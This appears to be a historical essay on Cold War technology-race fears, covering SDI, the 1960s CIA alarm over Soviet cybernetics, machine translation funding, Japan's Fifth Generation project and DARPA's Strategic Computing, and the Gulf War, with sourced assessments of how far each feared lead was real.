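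The commission recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, whose weakness had been the main argument for a new missile. For the longer term it wanted a small missile with a single warhead, which would be a less tempting target. The United States never deployed that missile, but in 2010 it decided to cut its remaining Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each. The Pentagon said it did this to reduce the incentive for either side to strike first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

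### The Strategic Defense Initiative as seen from Moscow

On 23 March 1983, shortly before the commission reported, Reagan announced research into a defence that could destroy missiles in flight. The research programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Much of the early interest was in lasers and other beam weapons based in space.

Soviet leaders saw the Strategic Defense Initiative as part of a plan for a first strike. Neither side expected a shield to stop a full-scale attack, but if the United States struck first and destroyed most Soviet missiles, even an imperfect shield might stop many of the few hundred left. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* notes that American analysts reasoned about Soviet defences in the same way. The new American missiles going into Europe, which could reach Soviet territory very quickly, made a first strike seem more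 plausible. Some Soviet officials also feared America's lead in electronics.

Soviet experts were less worried. A government commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet defence industry nevertheless used SDI to justify requests for money, and in July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes, one for defences on the ground and one for weapons in space. Most of the projects in them were not new. The government promised only to have the technology ready by 1995 in case it decided to deploy a defence.

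The most visible result was Skif, an anti-satellite laser project that dated from 1976. The industry had no suitable laser, so it prepared a partly equipped mock-up. By early 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government was trying to restrict weapons in space, so it cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The mock-up took off on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

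Velikhov and a group of Soviet scientists had meanwhile argued publicly that defeating a shield would be cheaper than copying it. In July 1987 the military and industry gave the leadership a detailed plan for defeating one, mostly with proven technology. Missiles could burn their engines for a shorter time, leaving less time to shoot at them, and could spin or carry a heat-absorbing coating so that a laser would not burn through. They could also release more decoys. Designers studied an SS-18 with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence eight targets instead of one early in the flight. Other weapons would attack the American satellites.

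The United States never built the shield. The Soviets built little of what they had planned, because they meant to use most of it only if arms talks failed or the United States abandoned the 1972 treaty. They flew a gliding warhead twice in 1990 and tested a new anti-satellite interceptor once. An improved version of an older anti-satellite system was in service from April 1991 to 1993.

Some Americans believe SDI helped to end the Cold War by confronting Soviet leaders with a technological contest their economy could not sustain. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, thought it had played some role, according to *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The best evidence for this view is how hard Gorbachev fought SDI. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the programme.

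Podvig reads the same events as evidence that SDI hindered arms cuts. The Soviets already wanted cuts, but fear of a missile shield made agreement harder. Once the countermeasures had reassured Soviet leaders, they dropped their objections and in 1987 signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles without limiting SDI. He also finds no sign that responding to SDI strained the Soviet economy, since the expensive projects had begun earlier and most of the new ones existed only on paper.

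His documents are strong evidence against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. They are weaker evidence on whether it deepened Soviet leaders' doubts about their own system, since people seldom record such doubts in weapons plans. But if the threat of a shield had forced the concessions, the Soviets would probably have made them when they feared it most. They made the crucial one in 1987, after their own experts had told them how to penetrate it.

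## The Soviet cybernetics scare, 1961 to 1966

In September 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union did not have the lead in missiles that American officials had feared. In October 1962, some of the same officials heard that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in the use of computers. The warning concerned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded the subject with a 1948 book.

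The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Wiener saw feedback in animals as well as machines, and his followers looked for it in brains, factories and societies. Some Soviet economists concluded that planners could keep a national economy on target in the same way, if they had enough measurements and fast enough computers.

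### Why Soviet reformers took up cybernetics

Under Stalin, the Soviet press called cybernetics a pseudo-science. The campaign began in May 1950 with a journalist who knew the subject only from an issue of Time magazine, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). Soviet libraries then withdrew Wiener's book, but the armed forces, which were building computers for weapons research, kept it in their secret libraries. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found a copy in 1952 and decided that cybernetics was serious science. In August 1955, two years after Stalin's death, he and two eminent mathematicians published an article defending cybernetics in a philosophy journal that had been attacking it. One of the mathematicians, Sergei Sobolev, had worked on the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, which gave the article some protection.

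Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, explains that the neutral mathematical language of cybernetics appealed to scientists who were tired of political interference, while officials hoped the field might give them control of information without Stalin's violence. Cybernetics also protected researchers in subjects that Stalin had suppressed. Geneticists could now call their work "biological cybernetics", and mathematical economists called theirs "economic cybernetics".

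The economists and computer specialists had the most ambitious plans. In 1959 Kitov proposed a national network of computer centres. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the armed forces would own the network and lend its spare capacity to economic planning in peacetime. The military did not want civilian work on its machines and turned him down. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kiev, proposed a much larger civilian system. It would have one centre in Moscow, several hundred in other cities and up to 20,000 local ones in factories and other workplaces, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. Glushkov expected it to take 30 years to complete.

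In October 1961, just before a Communist Party congress, supporters of cybernetics published a volume to promote it, called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The congress adopted a new Party Programme with a promise to make wide use of computers and cybernetics in industry, planning and accounting. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

### How the warning reached the White House

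American analysts read these publications with alarm. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) gives the fullest account of their reaction. In August 1961 senior CIA researchers reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". The agency set up a special branch to study the subject.

John Ford, who led the CIA's work on Soviet cybernetics, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at McNamara's house on 15 October 1962. News that the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba interrupted the briefing. Two days later, Ford sent a summary of it to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the president's staff. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He said that the Soviet bloc had a programme to use cybernetics to win the East–West conflict, and that the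 United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it.

Schlesinger went further on 20 October, when he wrote to Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 they might have whole groups of industries run by feedback from "self-teaching computers". He wrote that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

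In November Schlesinger raised the matter with the president, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare American and Soviet work. In February 1963, while the panel was meeting, Wiesner received a manuscript by George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré writer. Paloczi-Horvath predicted that without a crash programme, Americans in the late 1960s and early 1970s would worry about a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap" instead of the missile gap. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", but he still sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's further research and helped him publish a revised version of the manuscript.

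The warnings continued for several years. In February 1964 the CIA sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government. That November Ford lectured publicly on the subject at Georgetown University. In 1967 the head of the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which studied foreign weapons and science, warned that a computerised command centre in Moscow might one day impose its system on the United States.

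### A feared advantage without a weapon

The CIA's analysts mainly feared Soviet industrial output and the example it might set. They argued that if computers could coordinate every factory, Soviet output might rise so fast that cheap exports would disrupt world markets. The Soviet Union would then become a "model society", whose success would demoralise the West.

The third part of the argument concerned newly independent countries. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported that some Soviets hoped to show these countries how to guide social development scientifically, and thought this might be the decisive factor in the contest with the West.

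This was a prediction of victory without a war, so it doesn't fit the military meaning of "decisive advantage" in the earlier cases. It was also harder to support, because a missile's range and accuracy give some idea of what it can destroy, but nobody had ever planned a large economy by computer. Even a complete network would have helped the Soviet Union only if planners could use its data to make better decisions. Those decisions would have had to raise output enough to change the balance of world trade before American companies made similar gains with their own computers.

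### The planned network and the real one

The CIA's reports described the network as if it were well under way. The table's first two claims come from CIA reports quoted in Baltic Worlds, and the third comes from the 1966 report. The last column gives information that later emerged from Soviet records and memoirs, mostly about the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the government created in Moscow in 1963 to design the system.

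| CIA report | Claim | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1964 | Architects and engineers were drawing up plans for a central site in Moscow, already chosen | The institute had a few crowded rooms and no computer. Its new building was finished only in the mid-1970s |
| January 1965 | Computer centres would be linked within each region by 1967 | The institute got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school |
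| October 1966 | 350 computer centres might become nodes of the network | The centres rarely had more than one machine and had no links to each other |

The institute's first computer, a Ural-14B, was slow and unreliable and had little memory. To run even a few experiments, the staff had to connect it to a more powerful machine at their Leningrad branch, which gave the institute its first "network". Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968, and organisations that had one seldom let outsiders use it.

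Besides a shortage of computers, planners faced resistance from the ministries, which refused to give up the information and some of the decision-making power needed to run the economy from one system. In the mid-1960s the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence, which was building its own network, to open it to civilian use. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for and the economists got none, and that if the two cooperated, "neither of us will get any money". The institute soon dropped the network and worked on mathematical models instead.

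Historians broadly agree on this explanation. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, traces several proposals through the 1960s and 1970s as officials circulated, debated and revised them. Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, argues that competition among self-interested Soviet institutions killed the project, while the American government funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and encouraged researchers to cooperate on it.

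The Soviet government introduced computers widely in economic management in the 1970s, but each ministry built its own system, and the systems could not exchange data. According to Nautilus, the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s, or about 3,000 per citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron. Officials who wanted their results to look good also supplied false figures, which the computers then processed.

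The ministries' experience is evidence against the predicted advantage as well as the predicted network. The evidence is imperfect because the ministries built many systems, while Glushkov wanted one. A single network might have cut some of the duplicated paperwork, but factory managers would have had the same reasons to send it false figures.

### How analysts mistook plans for policy

Most of what the analysts reported did appear in the Soviet publications they read, but they mistook what the supporters of cybernetics wrote for a description of what the government was doing. The 1966 report begins with the claim that the Party had decided in 1961 to make cybernetics "an instrument of national policies". The Party Programme had endorsed the subject, but endorsing it was much easier than building a network, which needed money, machines and the cooperation of every ministry. Most officials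 remained sceptical. The CIA had made a similar mistake in 1959 when it accepted Khrushchev's boast about mass-producing missiles.

The analysts' method made some sense. The Soviet state censored everything its scientists published, so an article calling for a national network at least showed that the authorities allowed the idea. The analysts also had few other sources. Satellite photographs could show a computer centre, but not whether it exchanged data with another centre or whether a ministry would let it.

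Still, the 1966 report contained reasons for doubt. It said that the Soviets were at an early stage, that their industry was poor at producing computers, and that their best new machine, the BESM-6, used input and output equipment comparable to what Americans had had for six years. The number of computer centres that might join the network had risen from 240 to 350 in a year, but according to a footnote, the extra 110 had been "built or identified" in 1965. Some of the apparent growth may therefore have been old centres that the analysts had only just noticed.

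The breadth of the Soviet term "cybernetics" also misled them. The Soviet subject index that the CIA described had more than 80 main headings, including probability theory, game theory and mathematical genetics. Americans worked on all of these but seldom called them cybernetics. Some of the Soviet achievements in the report used American methods. A control system for a metal works relied on a mathematical principle from Richard Bellman of RAND, and Soviet builders scheduled large projects with their own version of PERT, an American technique. Ford was right that the United States had no national cybernetics programme, but the lack of one was a poor measure of how much relevant work Americans were doing.

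Another report, the CIA's *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (8 July 1964), also relied chiefly on published Soviet work. It judged that Soviet AI research was about as advanced as American research and would probably progress at least as fast. The analysts had good reason to respect Soviet theory, since the Soviet Union had outstanding mathematicians, who could do a great deal without computers. They had less reason to believe that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once the theory was ready.

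In June 1962 about 1,000 specialists met in Moscow to discuss the philosophy of cybernetics and argued openly about whether a machine could think. CIA analysts took such freedom as proof of how much the regime valued AI research, but the regime might equally have tolerated the argument because it saw no political danger in it.

The Soviet Union was spending seriously on computer research, but it had not committed to the national network that made the research look so threatening. In 1965 the government roughly doubled the number of cybernetics institutes, and planners designed a centre in Kiev with accommodation for 6,000 people. The CIA's *Weekly Surveyor* (1969) was still reporting a great expansion of the Kiev institute. The BESM-6 computer could perform up to a million operations a second and was a real advance on earlier Soviet machines.

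### What the American scientists concluded

Wiesner, who had known Wiener well at MIT, chose experts in several fields for his panel. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired it, and its members included the psychologist George Miller, the mathematician John Tukey and the economist Kenneth Arrow. The panel met several times in 1963. The study ended after Kennedy's assassination that November and Wiesner's resignation.

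The best surviving argument against the scare is a letter from Arrow. He wrote it on 1 November 1962, almost four weeks before Kennedy asked for a panel, although Baltic Worlds presents it as part of the panel's work. He thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research (mathematical analysis of how to run things efficiently) that American corporations together were already doing. The Soviets were collecting enormous amounts of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well.

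Arrow also doubted the promised advantage. He wrote that even if the United States could computerise its political decisions, its economy would not become perfectly stable. He argued that better information would do more for economic policy than more computing, and that computers might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". This was a stronger objection than pointing out that the Soviets had few computers. They could have bought or built more, but even a faster computer would not have revealed what consumers wanted or which factory managers were lying.

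Herbert Simon, a leading AI researcher who took part in the panel's work, recalled in his 1991 memoir that the CIA had sent Kennedy a thick report about a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics. He said the panel called it "a fairy story". "Alas, our panel was too honest," he wrote. He thought that if it had reported a real danger, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years.

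Simon was writing almost thirty years later and enjoyed telling the story against himself, so his account of the exact wording may not be reliable. But Arrow had reached a similar verdict at the time, and when Wiesner went to the Soviet Union in 1964 to look for himself, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

During the missile gap debate, Lanphier, whose company made missiles, had pressed the CIA to count more Soviet tests. By contrast, several members of Wiesner's panel worked in fields that would have gained from an alarming report, yet they rejected the alarm. Self-interest is therefore an unlikely explanation for their conclusion, though this doesn't prove they were right.

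### Did the scare pay for American AI research?

American AI research received a great deal of money from 1963 through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon agency created in 1958 in response to Sputnik. ARPA's computing office funded Project MAC, a large computing and AI project at MIT, as well as work elsewhere. Marvin Minsky, one of MIT's AI researchers, recalled that "there was no way to spend that much money".

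The timing and the personal connections are suggestive. J. C. R. Licklider, the head of ARPA's computing office, was an MIT psychologist who had attended Wiener's lectures and discussion group. He had worked closely with Rosenblith and Miller, who both joined the panel. He was also close to Wiesner and divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office, where he led another panel, on scientific and technical communications. He almost certainly heard the talk about Soviet cybernetics.

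Baltic Worlds goes further and argues that the scare focused American science administrators' attention on how people and computers could work together. But it cites no budget request or decision in which ARPA gave Soviet cybernetics as a reason for spending. The evidence shows that the same people were involved in the scare and the spending at the same time, but it doesn't show that one caused the other.

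Licklider would probably have acted much the same without the scare. He had published his idea of a network of shared computers in 1960, before the Soviet Party congress and Ford's briefing. He told Pentagon officials that commanders needed to work with a computer directly, and that it was ridiculous to make them submit a job and wait for the result. In 1963 he urged the research groups he funded to make their systems compatible so that they could exchange data. His successors built ARPANET, which went online in 1969, to let such groups share computers.

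Simon's remark also counts against a strong link between the scare and ARPA's funding of MIT. He believed the panel had given up a fortune by telling the truth, but by Minsky's account MIT still received more than it could spend. ARPA evidently did not need a Soviet cybernetics threat to justify the money. A general fear of Soviet technology did matter, since it had led to ARPA's creation.

The scare may have done cybernetics more harm than good. It associated the word with communism, and the FBI was already watching Wiener, a pacifist. Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cybernetician, recalled that the government neglected the field rather than suppressing it. This is one disappointed researcher's explanation, and cybernetics might have gone out of fashion anyway as computer science and AI became separate subjects.

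### Machine translation

American officials also watched Soviet work on machine translation. Borel, a senior CIA official, told Congress that the agency had been interested in the idea since 1951 (Borel 1960). In 1954 Léon Dostert of Georgetown University demonstrated a system that translated a few Russian sentences into English. It used only 250 words and six rules of grammar, according to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian*, but it helped bring in federal grants for the whole field. Dostert thought a few years of concentrated work would produce a computer that could translate scientific Russian in bulk.

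Sputnik made it seem more important to read Soviet science and follow Soviet computing. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) recalled that machine translation had received considerable support a decade earlier, and that there had been considerable interest in Soviet efforts to achieve it. In May 1960 a congressional subcommittee held four days of hearings on machine translation, published as the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960). The publication compared American programmes with research abroad, especially in the Soviet Union.

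Being ahead of the Soviets mattered less in machine translation than in missiles. Americans wanted to read Russian papers, and a machine that translated them well would be useful even if the Soviets had a better one. If no machine could translate well, a Soviet lead in the research would be harmless.

By 1964 the agencies paying for machine translation research wanted to know whether it was worth continuing, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to advise them. The committee estimated that the government had spent about $19.8 million on machine translation, with some $11.9 million coming from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA.

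The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), found that readers could understand most of a raw computer translation of a scientific text, but that it was slow and painful to read and sometimes wrong. A human editor could correct it, but in one comparison the edited version cost more than an ordinary human translation and took slightly longer. Licklider, who had moved to IBM, told the committee that he would not advise the company to offer such a service.

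Research on machine translation in the United States collapsed soon afterwards and did not recover for about two decades. Other research on computers and language also suffered, because most of the work then funded in that field was aimed at full translation (Hutchins 1996). The committee's case rested on price and quality, so it would have been just as strong if Soviet researchers had been ahead.

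## Computing in the 1980s: a feared Japanese lead and a real American one

In 1982, while American research on machine translation was still recovering from the cuts of the 1960s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a project to build computers that could reason, with translation as one intended use. The project soon convinced many Americans that Japan was about to take the lead in computing, but Japan never did. The United States meanwhile had a large lead over the Soviet Union. That lead attracted less attention until American forces used weapons that depended on it in the 1991 Gulf War.

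### The Fifth Generation project

Engineers sorted earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips holding many thousands of transistors. Japan's fifth-generation machines would differ in how they worked. They would store facts and general rules and draw conclusions from them, rather than carry out a sequence of steps as in an ordinary program. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother, such a machine would infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. A useful system might need thousands of rules and have to try many chains of inference, so the designers wanted hundreds of processors working at once.

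MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, to run the project, which cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) converts this to about $417 million and reports that the project employed around 100 young engineers.

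Japan wanted the project to bring it respect as well as better computers. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the project was partly an attempt to break the habit of copying foreign technology (*Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, 1983, a draft preserved by SAILDART). When the project ended, Shapiro (1992) recalled that Japan had hoped to refute the charge that it only exploited knowledge from abroad.

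McCarthy was reviewing *The Fifth Generation*, by Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that the wealth of nations would soon depend more on knowledge than on land, labour or capital. The country with the best machines for processing knowledge would then lead the world economy, and if Japan's project succeeded while America did nothing, power would shift to Japan.

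The claim about Japan was mainly about economic power. Japan was an American ally without nuclear weapons, and nobody expected it to attack. Military officials worried instead that Japanese competition might destroy the American chip industry and leave their weapons dependent on Japanese parts.

The fear of a Japanese lead had some basis. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips in about a decade, and had already badly hurt American makers of televisions and cars. But success in memory chips was weak evidence that Japan could build a machine that reasoned, which nobody yet knew how to do.

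### How the warning helped to pay for Strategic Computing

In the autumn of 1981, as Japan was unveiling its plans, the head of DARPA's computing office, Robert Kahn, proposed a large increase in American computer research. (DARPA had been called ARPA until 1972.) *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the resulting programme. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew funding before it was finished, and the book is often critical of the agency. Kahn believed that microelectronics, computer design and AI were all ready to advance after years of tight budgets. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, agreed, but needed an argument that would persuade Congress.

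Kahn and Cooper went to Japan to judge the threat. They came back believing the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical approach. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress.

Others sincerely believed the warning. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at MIT, was so alarmed that he wrote to the presidents of computer companies. Many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but he impressed Congress. When Cooper asked for $50 million for the first year, Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, urged him to spend much more. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983. That October, McCarthy had written in another draft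 from the same archive, SAILDART (1983), that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur their own governments.

The programme's official plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), made a military case that did not depend on Japan. It argued that American forces relied on computers to help them "hold the field against larger forces", which in practice meant the Soviet army. Existing computers were too rigid for this. In a recent conflict, a computerised radar had lost track of all four aircraft in a group when they approached together and then split up in four directions, and programmers at home needed several days to correct the fault. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such tactics in the field.

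### What the programme delivered

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. By 1993 it had spent $1.0 billion, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. Cooper insisted on promising three specific machines, one for each of the main armed services. Kahn objected that nobody could predict what the research would produce, or when.

| Project | Promised in 1983 | Result |
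|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle (Army) | Journeys of up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h in its 1987 demonstration; cancelled in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | An assistant that would understand speech, monitor the aircraft and advise on tactics | Worked in simulations; never finished |
| Battle management (Navy) | A system that would infer the enemy's intentions, then propose and test plans | Two systems that the Navy used for planning and analysis |

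DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need to carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers could manage 30 to 40 million. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle took almost 18 minutes to follow about a kilometre of road. Faster computers would not have solved every problem. Shadows, dirt on the road and the low autumn sun interfered with the vehicle's vision, and a program that worked on flat ground failed on hills.

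By the summer of 1987 the vehicle could plan its own route across open country and steer around bushes and gullies, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. But its builder, the aerospace company Martin Marietta, had to prepare for so many public demonstrations that it could seldom risk trying the newest research. The Army also showed little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

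The Pilot's Associate had strong support from the Air Force, whose engineers did much of the planning. In March 1988 a version built by Lockheed dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised a simulated pilot on how to evade an attack. It needed three hours to process 30 minutes of flight, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. DARPA was counting on faster computers to run it in real time, but the project ended before it produced a system that could fly in combat.

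The Navy's project did best. It relied mainly on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These advanced faster than computer vision. DARPA also worked closely with Pacific Fleet headquarters, which used the test version as if it were already in service.

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed to produce the promised machine intelligence but helped advance parallel computers, speech recognition and chip design. They also judge that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the programme. They credit several government programmes and private companies for this, and note that the Japanese may have been taking the wrong approach anyway. The growing lead is therefore poor evidence that the warning about Japan was needed.

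### Why ordinary processors overtook the special ones

The Japanese engineers built much of what they had planned. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that in October 1989 they presented a machine with 64 processors, although they had originally spoken of 1,000. By the end of the project they had one with 512. The project's own account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, calls it the fastest symbol-processing machine. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the enormous gains the researchers had demonstrated by using many processors at once.

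But there was little demand for such a machine. Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, reported that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure (Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*). ICOT had designed its processors specially for logical inference, while ordinary microprocessors improved every year. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, a special processor that is five times as fast when its design is finished will lose that advantage in less than five years. That leaves little time to manufacture the machine and write programs for it. The makers of ordinary processors could also spread the cost of each improvement over far more customers.

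American researchers made a similar mistake. DARPA bought them expensive computers designed for LISP, the main AI programming language, just as the field was turning to general-purpose workstations. In a 1984 report to the Pentagon, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks had recommended small, powerful computers of a kind already improving on the commercial market. He was largely right. In the 1990s Carnegie Mellon University, which had worked on DARPA's vehicle, ran one of its own self-driving cars with a commercial notebook computer.

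Japan did gain trained people. Tick thought ICOT had produced unusually many PhDs and had taught engineers from rival companies to share ideas. But Japan did not have exclusive access to the research. An American scientist told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that the Japanese were "completely open to us" and published all their results in research journals.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

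The Soviet Union was strong in computing in the 1950s, when an improved version of its BESM computer became the fastest in Europe, according to Nautilus. By the early 1970s it was years behind the United States. IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in 1964, and the Soviet Union and its allies did not bring out their copies, known as Ryad, until about 1972. By then IBM had already introduced its next family, the System/370.

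In 1985 a US government report on Soviet acquisition of Western technology estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The report supported the case for stricter export controls, so the government had a motive to show that bought and stolen technology was helping the Soviets catch up. Such estimates also compare only when each side first made a product, not how many it could make or how well they worked, and the Soviet Union was weak in both respects.

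The United States and its allies limited sales of computers to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) argues that these controls and the Soviet response to them together widened the gap between Soviet and Western computing. In 1967, under pressure from western European governments, the United States began to allow sales of production lines for low-performance computers to eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet government decided to rely on foreign designs and divert money from its own computer research. Its engineers turned to dismantling and copying Western machines. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

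If Cappiello is right, the export controls did much of their damage when the West partly relaxed them. The Soviets could then get enough Western technology to give up developing their own, but not the best of it. Copying also caused a delay, because Soviet engineers could not start until the original was on sale.

Even so, it is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have done better by itself. Copying IBM gave it access to a huge number of existing programs, and Cappiello does not think the Soviet industry was likely to catch up on its own. It would still have had a planned economy, in which ministries had already blocked the proposed national computer network. Planners who could order more of a known product could not tell in advance what researchers would need to develop the next one.

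### Offsetting Soviet numbers

The Soviet lag in electronics mattered to the Pentagon because NATO expected to face far more tanks than it had. In the 1950s the United States had relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its smaller army. The threat to use them became less believable once the Soviet Union could retaliate. In the 1970s and 1980s the Pentagon instead sought to offset Soviet numbers with guided weapons, stealth aircraft, better sensors and the networks to connect them, a strategy that later writers called the second offset (Lin, 2026, *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*).

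For example, an aircraft's radar would find tank columns far behind the front. Computers would pick out the tanks from the other signals and send their positions to a missile unit. Each missile would release several small weapons, which would steer themselves to individual tanks. Every stage needed small, fast and reliable electronics, which the Soviet Union had great difficulty making.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, told the Soviet army's newspaper in May 1984 that these weapons could make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in their effect. According to a later account by the American journalist Leslie Gelb, Ogarkov told him in a private conversation in 1983 that modern military power depended on computers, which small children played with in America but many offices in the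 Soviet Defence Ministry did not have. Ogarkov doubted that his country could catch up without an economic revolution.

Ogarkov wanted more money for advanced weapons, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, and Gelb published the conversation only in 1992. But Ogarkov's public remarks support the same conclusion. They are better evidence of a lead than Kennedy's warnings about missiles or Feigenbaum's about Japan, because Ogarkov had access to the weaker side's secrets. He was not conceding that the United States could defeat the Soviet Union, which could still destroy American cities even if its conventional forces lost.

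### The Gulf War

The new weapons had their first large test in 1991 against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August with an army modelled on the Soviet one. A coalition led by the United States bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a ground attack lasting 100 hours. About 240 coalition soldiers died in the fighting, and the tank losses, which Aschenbrenner cites, were extremely one-sided. Many American analysts had predicted thousands of American deaths before the war, so the advantage was, unusually, larger than most forecasters expected.

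Technology contributed a great deal. American tank crews had thermal sights, which detect heat, so they could see through darkness and blowing sand. They often hit Iraqi tanks whose crews could not see them. Stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad without loss. Satellite navigation helped large units cross open desert, although Lin notes that the portable receivers weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use.

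Strategic Computing also contributed to the war through DART, a scheduling program that helped plan the movement of troops and supplies. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Whether or not that is true, DART proved more useful in this war than the robot vehicle or the pilot's assistant.

Some early accounts exaggerated the role of advanced weapons. Only about 8 per cent of the bombs, by weight, were guided. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the stealth aircraft's bombs had hit their targets 41 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 80 per cent the Air Force had reported.

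Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, argued in 1996 that technology could not by itself explain the result of the 1991 Gulf War. Many US Marines attacked in older tanks or thinly armoured vehicles, yet their losses were about as low as those of Army units with the best equipment. The Iraqis also made basic mistakes. They often parked their tanks behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed the Americans where the tanks were and did not stop American shells. Some Iraqi units failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so the Americans surprised them.

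Biddle supported his argument with computer simulations of the battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed much of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade. In the simulations, American losses rose sharply if the Americans lost their technical advantages, but also if they kept them and the Iraqis prepared their positions properly. Biddle concluded that better weapons magnify a difference in skill. They let a well-trained army punish mistakes severely, but help it much less against an enemy that makes few.

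Biddle's critics replied that he gave too little credit to the bombing, which had led many Iraqi soldiers to desert or surrender before the ground attack. But some Republican Guard units did stand and fight, and the Americans destroyed them with very few losses, so the result of those battles needs another explanation. Biddle's simulations depend on their assumptions, but the Marines' low losses are evidence that advanced equipment was only part of the explanation.

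Iraq was also a much easier opponent than the Soviet Union, which these weapons were designed to fight. The coalition had five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq hardly interfered. The coalition had at least as many troops in the area as Iraq did, so its weapons did not have to make up for smaller numbers. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally. If the Soviet army had been collapsing in the same way, its government could have threatened to destroy American cities.

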